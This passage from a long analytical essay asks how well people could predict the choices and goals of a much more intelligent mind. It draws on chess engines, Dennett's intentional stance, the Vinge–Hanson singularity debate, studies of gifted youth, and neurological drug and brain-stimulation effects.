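| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the tests were small. The first three had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. Converted from percentages, their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching to 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle. Some of the gain could be due to practice or luck, because Schut and colleagues describe no control group that took the second test without being taught, and they acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

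One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were missing. AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, which tempts the opponent to push a pawn forward one square, and then moves the bishop back to a more modest position. With the pawn on its new square, AlphaZero can give up its queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The bishop's detour looks like a waste of time, and the grandmaster given this puzzle moved the bishop straight to the modest square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained why it worked. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles based on this idea before the teaching, and two of four new ones afterwards.

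One grandmaster didn't seem to learn another idea, valuing space on the board above captured pieces. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed a later one based on the same idea. Schut and colleagues noticed that after the teaching, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They could evidently imagine the program's move but didn't trust it enough to play it. They would probably have scored higher if the task had been to name several moves that AlphaZero might make.

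So teaching seems to make the moves somewhat easier to predict, though even these players missed more than half of them. The puzzles were deliberately hard and unfamiliar, so the scores don't measure how often a grandmaster could predict AlphaZero in an ordinary game.

### From games to enhanced people

A chess rating reflects years of practice as well as talent, so the Maia results are about predicting people who are better at chess, not necessarily more intelligent. Gill and Prowse measured intelligence, but only among students at one university. An enhanced human seven standard deviations above the mean would be much further from the rest of us than their high scorers were from their low scorers. Only the machines in these studies were that far beyond human ability.

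People trying to predict the first enhanced human would be like the program that had studied only 1100-rated players and then had to predict masters. That program still got 46 per cent of the moves right, which is somewhat encouraging. But it was typically choosing among a few dozen legal moves at most, and someone running a company or a laboratory has far more options. The forecasts should improve as a record of the enhanced person's decisions built up, as Maia's did when it studied games by stronger players, unless she kept getting more intelligent and the record went out of date.

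She might also be willing to explain her thinking, and asking her would be easier than extracting ideas from AlphaZero's network. The grandmasters' results suggest that her explanations would help, but that experts in her field would still fail to predict many of her decisions.

This evidence all concerns strategy, because a game's rules are fixed and its goal is known. When AlphaGo played move 37, Lee could be certain that its goal was to win. If an enhanced colleague turned down a promotion she had wanted for years, we would have to ask whether she had found a cleverer route to the same goal or now wanted something else.

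## If we know what a smarter mind wants, can we predict what it will bring about?

Often we can, because a person who wants a result can usually reach it in more than one way. Suppose your sister is flying in for your wedding and the airline cancels her flight. You don't know whether she will take a later plane, catch a train or hire a car, but you are fairly sure she will be there. She picks each new step because it gets her to the wedding, so most things that go wrong on the way don't change where she ends up. If you released a balloon outside her house, every gust of wind would change where it landed, because nothing would bring it back on course.

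If she were much better at solving travel problems, you would be even surer of seeing her and even less able to predict her route, because she would find connections you had never heard of.

### RandomBlue

Chess is an exact example of this. The spectator who gave Deep Blue's 20 possible moves equal chances had no idea which was best, but the contrast with a random player also holds for a spectator who knows some chess. Suppose in each position this spectator gives, say, 40 per cent to the move that looks best, 25 per cent to the next, and small chances to a dozen others. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random with those same probabilities. The spectator's forecasts for the next move are again identical for both players, but the spectator still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

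The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a version of this with a human champion in *Expected Creative Surprises*. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, tries to predict Garry Kasparov's moves. A randomised Kasparov, which picks each move with the probability Yudkowsky assigns to it, would play even worse than Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky would always choose the best move he could see and the randomised player would choose it only as often as he thinks Kasparov would.

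Suppose that at each turn, the moves that look like blunders to the spectator have a combined probability of 3 per cent. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has about a 70 per cent chance of playing at least one of them, and most will be real blunders. Deep Blue may play such moves just as often, but only when its search has scored them above every alternative.

A spectator can hold the same expectations about every move and opposite expectations about the game only because their computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, they could work through every possible game, multiply the probabilities of its moves, and add up the results for the games that Deep Blue wins. The total would be the same for both players. A real spectator can't do that calculation, so they rely on knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, and this knowledge doesn't show up in their forecast of any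 single move.

A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay asks what would happen if Kasparov forecast his own moves. His randomised double would then be very strong, and if Kasparov could solve chess completely, it would be as strong as he was. The difference between a player and the randomised double therefore depends on how much the forecaster doesn't know. Another reader suggests that the double is weak because it works one move at a time, so it may drop one plan for another. But according to a reply, most chess programs also carry no plan over from move to move, and they play very well. Their moves fit together because the programs choose every move with the same goal.

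### Assuming that the player wants to win

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions (the design stance), and someone who knows the state of the hardware can trace the electricity through it (the physical stance). Both would work in principle, but the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for either. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as if it wanted to win, work out what information it had, and ask what the most rational move would be. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It requires only that the machine's behaviour is easier to predict if we talk as though it has beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does.

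Dennett was trying to predict moves, and he gave several reasons why this might fail. The machine's opponent may not know its goals or what information it has. The goals may not single out one best move. Or the opponent may be worse than the machine at finding the best move, which is essentially Vinge's Principle.

Only some of these failures prevent you from predicting the result. If you can't find the machine's best move, or if several moves are equally good, you can still assume that it wants to win and plays well, and so expect it to win. But if you don't know its goal, you can't predict the result.

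That problem never comes up with a chess computer. Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it is a machine for playing chess, unlike any person or animal. The rules of chess supply one goal, which everybody knows and which stays the same throughout the game. The game also ends, and anyone can check the final position. The woman whose father keeps falling wants him to be safe, but she also wants to keep her job and to be thought a good daughter, and how much each of these matters to her may change from month to month. Her friend has to guess how much each one matters, and there is no final position that would show whether the guess was right.

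It is also hard to notice when you have guessed someone's goal wrongly. Dennett observed that when we mispredict people, we first change our minds about what they knew or wanted, and only later doubt that they are rational. If an enhanced woman does something baffling, some goal will nearly always make it look brilliant. An observer who chooses the goal afterwards can therefore explain everything she does without being able to predict any of it. To test a belief about what she wants, the observer has to state in advance both the belief and what result would count against it.

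### Two possible goals

Suppose the woman's friend thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her goal is A, keeping her father safe, and a 20 per cent chance that it is B, letting him live as he likes even if he sometimes falls. With ordinary ability, she has a 50 per cent chance of achieving her goal, whichever it is. Enhancement raises this to 95 per cent. For simplicity, assume that each result happens only if she aims for it, and that enhancement doesn't change her goal.

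| | Before enhancement | After enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A and achieves it | 40% | 76% |
| She wants A and fails | 40% | 4% |
| She wants B and achieves it | 10% | 19% |
| She wants B and fails | 10% | 1% |

The enhancement raises the probability of the friend's best guess, that the father will be safe, from 40 to 76 per cent. So the friend can predict the outcome much better, even though the woman's actions have become harder to predict.

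The main reason for doubt has changed, though. Before the enhancement, the chance that A would not come about was 60 per cent, made up of a 40 per cent chance that she would try for A and fail and a 20 per cent chance that she wanted B. Afterwards the total is 24 per cent, because the chance that she tries for A and fails has dropped to 4 per cent while the chance that she wants B is still 20 per cent. However able she becomes, the friend can't be more than 80 per cent sure of A without learning more about what she wants.

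Enhancement might also make the friend less sure of her goal, if wants change with ability, which the next section discusses. In this example, the friend could lose a lot of confidence and A would still be at least as likely as before, as long as the friend remained at least 42 per cent sure that she wants A.

High ability also makes results better evidence of what somebody wanted. Suppose a year goes by and the father is still not safe. If the woman has ordinary ability, there is a 67 per cent chance that she wanted him safe and failed. If she is enhanced, the chance is only 17 per cent, and the friend should conclude that she probably wanted something else. But this evidence comes only after the result, which is too late if the goal was dangerous.

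Her actions come sooner but are harder to interpret. Suppose she buys her father a bicycle. The friend thinks there was a 5 per cent chance of her doing that if she wanted him safe, and a 30 per cent chance if she wanted him to live as he likes. The friend was 80 per cent sure that she wants him safe, and should now be only 40 per cent sure. But the 5 per cent is a guess about how a far cleverer person would prevent falls, and the friend is bad at guessing that. Perhaps she has worked out that cycling will strengthen his legs and improve his balance. If she would have been as likely to buy the bicycle to keep him safe as to let him live as he likes, the purchase is no evidence of which goal she has. If Deep Blue had made a comparably odd move, a spectator would have put it down to skill, because there was no other goal to consider.

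The example also assumes that both goals were already achievable. Enhancement matters most for wishes that used to be hopeless. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a civil servant wants to rule the country. With ordinary ability, the chance of succeeding might be 1 in 100,000, so the overall risk is 1 in 10 million, which is small enough to ignore. If enhancement raised the chance of success to 1 in 10, the overall risk would be 1 in 1,000. The civil servant's past behaviour would be little help in judging whether they had the wish, because people seldom act on wishes they have no hope of fulfilling.

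Enhancement also won't give everyone a 95 per cent chance of success. Some goals are impossible for any mind to achieve, and some depend on beating other people. We could be confident that Deep Blue would beat a club player, but not that it would beat another Deep Blue. If two equally enhanced people wanted opposite things, we could not predict from their goals alone which of them would succeed.

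### What almost everyone needs first

Even when we have little idea what someone ultimately wants, we can often predict some of what they will seek along the way. People who want to cure a disease, found a religion or build a large model railway all need money, and they all need to stay alive and out of prison. They would also all benefit from knowing more. An enhanced human or an emulation is therefore likely to seek resources, safety and knowledge under a very wide range of goals.

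Dennett made a limited version of this point about creatures on a distant planet. If natural selection had shaped them, we could work out their needs and the threats they faced, and ascribe desires to them accordingly, without assuming that they shared any peculiarly human tastes. We could not suppose that they normally wanted their own destruction. Dennett's reasoning starts from the needs of evolved creatures, while the argument from usefulness applies to anything that must survive to pursue its goal.

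These predictions help us anticipate conflict. If two enhanced scientists both need the only suitable laboratory, we can expect them to compete for it even if we don't know what either wants it for.

An intermediate aim that serves many final goals is easy to predict, but for the same reason it is poor evidence about which of those goals someone has. Suppose the friend is 80 per cent sure that the woman's goal is A and 20 per cent sure that it is B, and then sees her start to save money. If she would be 90 per cent likely to save under either goal, the friend has learned nothing about which one she has. If she would be 90 per cent likely to save under A and 80 per cent likely under B, the friend's confidence in A rises only from 80 to about 82 per cent.

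How much she gathers, and when she stops, can be more revealing. Looking after one elderly man takes a flat and perhaps a nurse, so if the woman were still accumulating money after her first hundred million, her friend would have good reason to suspect another goal. In a human, it might also mean that the money was never just a means. People like wealth, safety and learning for their own sake, and they like the status these bring, so it may be hard to say whether an enhanced human's aim is intermediate.

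### The argument over Vinge's wall

All this goes against the idea, which Vinge seemed to hold, that we can know nothing about minds much smarter than our own. He used the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which he described in his 1993 essay as "a throwing-away of all the human rules". He also wrote of an opaque wall across the future, and people would understand what lay behind it about as well as goldfish understand people.

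In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson sought serious criticism of this idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, which was popular with people who hoped that technology would transform human life.

Hanson's own comment criticized the goldfish comparison for assuming that minds can be ranked on a scale and that none can understand those far above it. Hanson thought it mattered far more whether a mind can think in abstractions at all. A goldfish apparently can't, so it doesn't understand us or anything else. People have language general enough to express almost any claim, and their sciences of the mind already cover many possible kinds of mind. They also work in groups that run systems no single member understands. Even if we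 needed new concepts to understand the new minds, Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. On this view, prediction gets harder the further ahead we look, as it usually does, but smarter minds don't create a point beyond which we can't predict at all.

Hanson also used economics, which lets us predict something about the results of greater intelligence without knowing anybody's goal. Computers had in effect been making engineers smarter for decades, but chips had not improved any faster, because designing them had also become harder. Similarly, a person who becomes much more able may take on harder problems and succeed no more often than before, so figures like the 95 per cent in the example above may be unreliable. Hanson's later, much more detailed forecasts about emulations are discussed below.

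None of this conflicts with Vinge's Principle. We can often understand an idea once somebody explains it even if we couldn't have thought of it first, as Fan Hui found with AlphaGo's move 37. Hanson's argument makes it plausible that we could understand what an enhanced person wanted and why it mattered to her, but it gives us no reason to think we could predict her specific actions.

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He was confident only of a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He described a superhuman creature whose conscious part was no deeper than a human being but had extraordinarily good intuition, because it drew on vast unconscious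 processing. An enhanced person like that might tell us her goals in words we understand, yet be no more able than we are to explain how she knows what to do.

In *Singularity*, a follow-up message to the list, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to how soon the singularity would happen. Vinge had softened his position considerably, but part of his original worry survives. *Re: The Singularity*, a post from July 1998, points out that people in 1798 couldn't predict how 1898 would turn out either. According to the post, Vinge was troubled that we might be unable even to *imagine* the possibilities.

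That is a difficulty for the example of the two goals, in which the friend divided 100 per cent between A and B and left nothing for a goal nobody had thought of. Suppose the friend sets aside 15 per cent for such a goal. Enhancement then makes that goal more likely to be achieved, as it does with A and B, but the friend can't say what the result would look like.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that prediction depends mainly on knowing values. In his comment he called unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that we can't learn more about the world after the singularity than the little we know now. If we believed that, we would have no reason to try to make things go well, since we couldn't anticipate the effects of our actions. Bostrom reasoned that human beings will create the first superintelligences, or may become them, and that advanced technology will give those minds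 great power to make the world fit their values. He thought that if we can work out what the most influential people will value at that time, we can list a fairly small number of ways the future might go. He compared these to tracks, each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies one set of values. If several independent minds ended up competing, we could predict some of their behaviour from economics instead.

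This takes the example of the two goals to its limit. As the chance of success approaches 100 per cent, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the goal. If we also knew the goal, we would know roughly what was coming. Vinge had once similarly suggested that after the singularity, any goal a human could state and objectively measure might be attainable. In his 1998 reply, he accepted that another commenter, Michael Nielsen, had given good examples of clear goals that would stay out of reach.

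Bostrom admitted that we might know a mind's values and still not know what would satisfy them. If a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible in the universe, we might be unable to work out what such a universe would look like. Human goals often have this problem on a smaller scale. The friend might correctly predict that the woman will give her father the life he wants, without knowing whether that life involves a bicycle, a second marriage or a boat. "She will get what she wants" is a useful forecast only if we can describe what she wants in enough detail to recognise it, as we can with checkmate.

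Bostrom's tracks are also simpler than we should expect from a person. He imagined a single value pursued as far as possible, whereas most people want several things, and only a limited amount of each.

Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, thought that the most conservative kind of upload, an emulation that is only faster than the original person, would stay closer to what we know. Such people "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would take them only as far as the original blueprint allowed. If he was right, a friend trying to predict what a sped-up person wants would at least have a complete list of possible goals. An emulation that was also more intelligent might want things that were not on the list.

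Bostrom's forecast works only if the powerful mind keeps its values. He was sure that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and choose a worthier purpose. He wrote that this tendency might at most be a law of human psychology, though even that was unclear, and that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. But an enhanced human or an emulation would have one, so the tendency, if it exists, could apply to them.

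## Does greater intelligence change what a person wants?

Nobody knows whether greater intelligence changes what a person wants, because nobody has made a person much more intelligent. The question matters because, in the example of the father who keeps falling, the friend could be no surer of the outcome than of the woman's goal, and raising her intelligence might change that goal. The closest evidence comes from people who were unusually able from childhood, and from people whose brains differ for other reasons, such as a drug, an implant or a missing stretch of chromosome.

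### Gifted children as adults

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed very able young Americans since the 1970s. Most took the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds, at 12 or 13, and the project invited those who scored in about the top 1 per cent for their age. Some also filled in the Study of Values, a questionnaire on how much weight a person gives to truth, usefulness, beauty, kindness, power and religion. Those concerns are close to motives, while the choice of a degree is more like a goal.

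*Assessing Vocational Preferences Among Gifted Adolescents Adds Incremental Validity to Abilities* (Achter, Lubinski and colleagues, 1999) compared 432 participants' SAT scores and values at 13 with the degrees they had finished by 23, sorted into maths and science, humanities, and everything else. SAT scores alone explained 10 per cent of the differences between the three groups, values alone explained 21 per cent, and the two together explained 23 per cent. So among these very able children, values predicted field of study better than relative strength in maths or words did.

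Even with both SAT scores and values, the statistical method put only 60 per cent of the participants in the right group. Guessing maths or science for everyone would have been right 53 per cent of the time. The method correctly identified only 12 of the 67 humanities graduates.

The same patterns were still informative when the participants reached 50. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, followed up 677 of them, about 12 per cent of whom had become eminent in careers such as professor, executive, judge or writer. Their abilities and values at 13 helped predict which kind of eminence they would reach, and the result held up in a second group of 605 science and engineering graduate students. Bernstein described two people equally gifted in maths to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center as an example. One who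 cares strongly about truth and little about religion or helping people is much more likely to excel in a university laboratory, while one with stronger economic and social values is more likely to do something like launch a software company. If high intelligence pulled everyone towards the same goals, those two careers should be more alike.

Values at 13 could predict a career even if the person later stopped holding them, because early choices are hard to undo. Researchers tested more directly whether interests and values last by giving people the same questionnaire twice. Lubinski, Benbow and Ryan (1995), in *Stability of Vocational Interests Among the Intellectually Gifted From Adolescence to Adulthood*, measured the interests of 162 participants at 13 and again at 28. *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values* (1996) did the same for the values of 203 participants, 20 years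 apart. The typical correlation between the first and second results was 0.46 for interests and 0.37 for values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the participants kept exactly the same order, from whoever cared most about art, say, to whoever cared least, and 0 would mean that the first order didn't help predict the second.

For 42 per cent of people, the interest that was strongest at 13 was still strongest at 28, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. Some people had almost the same pattern of interests at both ages, while at least one person's pattern had nearly reversed.

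People's wants can change a good deal without enhancement, and very able people don't seem unusual in this. Lubinski and colleagues cite earlier work in which adults' interests typically correlated about 0.6 with their interests 12 years earlier. For the gifted group, who were first tested as children, the correlation on the same scales was 0.51 over 15 years. For teenagers in general, *Stability and change of basic personal values* gives correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 over only three years. These are loose comparisons because the ages and questionnaires differ, but they don't suggest that high ability makes people's wants more or less stable.

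But all these participants had been very able since childhood, and nobody raised their intelligence between the two questionnaires. The Study of Values would also miss some important changes, because it makes people weigh their concerns against each other. Someone whose six concerns had all faded by half would get the same scores as before.

Achter and colleagues provide slight evidence about people higher up the scale. Of the 432 participants whose degrees they studied, 75 belonged to a group chosen for scoring at about the level of the top 1 in 10,000, which is about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean and roughly halfway to the target of seven. They found no significant sign that values predicted degrees any differently in the more selective groups, though 75 people are too few to rule out a difference.

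### Siblings and their politics

Tobias Edwards and colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied ordinary differences in ability within families, using 213 pairs of siblings who had grown up in the same home (Dolan, 2024, *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*). They had each person's IQ and polygenic scores for cognitive performance and education, the kind of genetic total that companies use to compare embryos. Around 2017 they asked the siblings about politics. The sibling with the higher IQ or the higher genetic score tended to be more liberal, including on economic questions, and less authoritarian. Dolan reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so we can't tell how often someone who knew both siblings' scores would correctly guess which was more liberal.

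Siblings make a good comparison because chance largely decides which of their parents' variants each inherits. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, about half of what these scores predict about education and cognitive ability in the general population comes from differences between families. Comparing siblings removes those differences. But only 82 of Edwards's pairs were biological siblings. In the rest, at least one sibling was adopted, so their genetic differences came from having different birth families.

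Edwards points out that the variants might also affect a person's politics in ways unrelated to intelligence. That would hardly matter to parents who chose an embryo by its genetic score, since their child would get all of the variants' effects. It matters much more if we want to predict what a drug or an implant would do to an adult.

Political views combine motives and beliefs. Two sisters may be equally upset by poverty but disagree about whether higher taxes would reduce it. So Edwards's result could mean that intelligence changes people's beliefs, and therefore their goals, but not their motives.

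Earlier research usually found that more intelligent people were more conservative about economics, the opposite of what Edwards found. He suspects that the link has changed over time and depends on the surrounding culture, and he notes that intelligent people have been drawn to many contradictory ideas, some of them dangerous. If he is right, we would need to know which ideas a person will encounter to predict which way their politics will move as they become more intelligent.

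### Drugs and electrodes

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and the pursuit of rewards. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, to help patients move. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) measured how common these disorders are among 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers randomly selected patients from those visiting specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and a drug manufacturer supported the work. The assessors did not know which drugs the patients took. MDedge gives these percentages from an early presentation of the results.

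| Compulsive behaviour | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Buying | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Binge eating | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Any of the four | 17 | 7 |

These patients had the problem when they were interviewed, but more people are affected at some point over a longer period. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* describes a five-year French study of 411 patients, led by Jean-Christophe Corvol. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* reports that 46 per cent of those taking agonists developed such a disorder during that time.

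The drug is a more likely cause than the disease. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports on 103 patients who had not yet taken any Parkinson's drugs. None of them met the formal criteria for a disorder, and a looser screening test flagged about the same share of them as of healthy people. Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013), in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, also cite clinical reports that the behaviour goes away when patients stop taking the agonist or take less of it.

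So a treatment for movement problems also affected how some patients spent their money and time. It is less clear whether it gave them new motives. The German guideline defines these disorders as a failure to resist an impulse. A patient may always have enjoyed betting and only become worse at resisting it, in which case he had the same motives as before in a different balance. This distinction makes little difference to anyone trying to predict him, because a friend who had known him as a cautious man for 40 years would not expect him to start gambling in either case. But 83 per cent of the patients on agonists had none of the four disorders when the researchers saw them, so most patients' friends would not have been surprised in this way.

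One proposed enhancement resembles these drugs, though the drugs themselves don't make anyone more intelligent. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests treating adult brains with signalling molecules that might, for example, restore a childlike capacity for learning. The side effects are unknown, according to the essay.

In deep brain stimulation, a more drastic treatment, surgeons implant electrodes that send a current into a small region of the brain. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some Parkinson's patients have become hypersexual after the treatment and others have reported more apathy. Philosophers have written a great deal about what such changes mean for a person's identity. In 2018 Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand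 studies to support this discussion, which they called a speculative bubble.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the trials Gilbert wanted might be unable to show whether stimulation changes personality *directly*. This seems fair, since a patient whose tremor stops may go back to work, no longer need her husband's help and take less of her dopamine drug, and any of these could change how she behaves. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, still listed the lack of randomised trials among the weaknesses of the research. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* points out that scholars have not agreed on how to define personality. This dispute doesn't show that stimulation leaves motives unchanged, since the studies that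 could show it mostly don't exist.

Within a year of the procedure, an enhanced adult would probably have new colleagues, more money and new offers. If she then wanted different things, we might not be able to tell whether the procedure or her new life had changed her motives.

Doctors also use deep brain stimulation to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, and there they aim to change how the patient thinks and behaves. According to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, quieting the obsessive thoughts can leave patients clearer-headed and better able to act on their own desires. A patient who used to spend four hours a day washing her hands and now spends that time with her children behaves very differently, but she may have wanted to be with them all along.

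### Can one ability grow without disturbing the rest?

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that enhancing the brain would probably have side effects. Natural selection tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts as they were at the time. This made the brain tolerant of common problems, such as the loss of a single neuron, but there is no reason to think it would tolerate a larger frontal cortex. Yudkowsky cited psychosis as evidence that this tolerance can be narrow. A chemical imbalance in the brain so slight that researchers struggle to find it may be enough to convince a student that everyone around him is in a conspiracy.

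Even if one change works, each further change acts on a brain that is further outside the range that evolution tested, and eventually the brain may be unable to tolerate another. Testing each change on a copy first might not help, because some kinds of madness could take a long time to appear. Yudkowsky also worried that the balance of someone's emotions could change and their goals could shift gradually without their noticing.

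A reader of the essay experienced something like this on a small scale. An antidepressant greatly improved the reader's mood and energy but also made them prone to pointless arguments, a change that a less introspective person might have missed. Another reader objected that everyone's goals drift throughout life, and that people are usually glad of it because the new goals are better by their new standards. A third replied that someone who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret it either. The third reader seems right that being content afterwards proves very little. Whether someone would approve of a change beforehand, after thinking it through, is a separate question.

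Yudkowsky's main example was Williams syndrome, which occurs when a particular stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. People with it typically have an IQ of around 60 (Bownds, 2007, *Williams Syndrome*), but they are very talkative and extraordinarily friendly. As children, they lack the normal fear of strangers. Scientific American's *Williams Syndrome and the Brain* (1997) reports that a teenage girl with an IQ of 49 drew an almost unrecognisable elephant and then described its "fan ears, ears that can blow in the wind".

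Yudkowsky took his explanation from Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*. In Williams syndrome, the back of the cortex is smaller than usual, but the frontal lobes are about the normal size. Deacon suggested that because the frontal lobes are relatively large, signals from them, including some social emotions, dominate more than they should. If so, enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex to make them smarter might upset the same balance and change how much they want company.

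That explanation may be wrong. Bownds describes a different one, in which angry or dangerous faces fail to activate a pathway from the frontal cortex to the amygdala that normally responds to them. That would explain the missing fear without any general imbalance, but it would tell us much less about what happens when part of a brain gets bigger. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people with the syndrome are good at talking because it is the one skill they can practise, but Yudkowsky replied that practice would hardly explain a child with no fear of strangers.

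On any of these accounts, losing one stretch of DNA affects both people's abilities and how much they want to be with others, so abilities and motives are not neatly separate in the brain. But the syndrome lowers intelligence and shapes the brain from before birth, so it doesn't show what would happen to the motives of an adult whose intelligence increased.

### How far outside the tested range?

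Several readers thought Yudkowsky had made the brain sound too delicate. One cited a review in which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano called robustness a fundamental characteristic of biological systems. Another pointed out that bodies tend to evolve as fairly independent modules, which is partly why a transplanted kidney works. A third thought the brain would adapt to moderate changes if they came slowly enough, as it often does after injury.

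The Parkinson's figures offer some support to both sides, since most patients on agonists had no compulsive disorder when the researchers saw them but a substantial minority did. An enhanced brain could also adapt well and still have a different balance of affection and ambition than before. We judge a brain's recovery from injury mainly by whether the person can walk, talk and remember again, which doesn't show whether their motives have changed.

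Another reply is about why evolution hasn't already made us smarter. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes a rule called "Algernon's law": if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably has no effect on how many descendants people leave, or reduces the number. But the disadvantage may no longer matter. A brain that used more energy was a serious problem when food was scarce, and until surgeons could perform caesareans safely, a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal.

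Sometimes, though, the disadvantage could be a change in what people want. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a gene variant that makes someone a genius who wants only one child. Natural selection would eliminate that variant, but a person who cared more about physics than about grandchildren might happily accept it. The enhancement would be safe by most medical standards, but it would still change what the person wants.

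The method of enhancement therefore matters a great deal. Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly to methods that strengthen some parts of the brain and not others, such as an implant that adds millions of connections between two regions. One reader pointed out that it hardly applies to an emulation that runs every part faster by the same factor, because the balance between the parts stays the same. Another replied that the brain has no single clock and learns by linking events that occur close together in time, so a sped-up mind might learn badly from a world running at normal speed. An emulation's circumstances would change too. For an emulation running a thousand times faster than normal, a week between visits from her father would feel like 19 years. Her affection for him might survive that, but most people have never experienced such long separations.

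Using gene variants that people already have looks safer than inventing new ones, because each variant has been tested in many human brains. The essay on amplification methods recommends this approach, and recommends stopping at seven standard deviations because going further would add unnecessary risk. A child who gained two or three standard deviations this way would be about as able as the people the precocious youth study has followed for decades, who have a recognisably human variety of motives.

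The child's genome would be much less ordinary. According to the essay, the available genetic scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is about a third. Raising a child's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise the child's IQ by a little more than three. One person in a few thousand has an IQ that far above the mean by chance, but nobody has ever had a score ten standard deviations above it. To raise IQ by seven standard deviations, the score would have to rise by about 20. If the scores predicted IQ more accurately, the required rise would be smaller, but never less than seven.

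That far from the average, links too weak to notice among ordinary people could become important. Suppose the score has a correlation of minus 0.05 with how much people care about others' suffering. It would explain only a quarter of 1 per cent of the differences between people, and a study of a few hundred siblings would almost certainly miss the link. If the effects kept adding up in the same way, a score 20 standard deviations above average would reduce that concern by a full standard deviation, leaving an otherwise average child less compassionate than about 84 per cent of people. The effects might not keep adding up, but then IQ might not rise as predicted either. The designers could try to pick variants that didn't affect compassion, but only if somebody had already detected the link.

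## Would a person who understood themselves far better still want the same things?

An enhancement that left all of a person's motives unchanged could still change her goals, because goals depend on beliefs as well as motives. Some of those beliefs are about herself, and a much more intelligent person would probably understand herself better.

In the simplest case, the person is missing a fact. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would ask for that box if he knew. Anyone who knows what Fred wants and where the diamond is can predict the switch. An enhanced person will be harder to predict, because she will sometimes change her choice because of facts that only she has discovered.

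People can also be wrong about why they want something. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact Fred hates Steve and has made up this explanation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky expects that a less hateful Fred would give up the plan and be horrified by his earlier self. Even if Fred still hated Steve, his principle might be enough to stop him once he saw that hatred was his motive. A friend who knew about both the hatred and the principle might predict this change better than Fred could.

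Learning where a desire came from doesn't always weaken it, though. A man who realises he took up the piano to please his mother might stop playing, or he might find he now loves it for its own sake. Predicting which would require knowing both what he would discover and how he would feel about it.

### When a goal stops making sense

Sometimes a person learns that what they want is not what they thought it was. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* describes what an agent goes through when its ontology, its picture of what the world consists of, changes. Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* illustrates this with a robot that collects spare change around the house. The robot's picture of the world contains everyday objects such as coins. A prankster replaces it with one based on particle physics, which contains only particles and no coins, so the robot's goal no longer refers to anything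 and it crashes.

Dai thinks people are in a similar position. We ordinarily picture the world as containing ourselves, other people and lifeless matter, and our wants are about those things. For instance, we imagine pain as an amount attached to each person like a label, but physics has no such labels.

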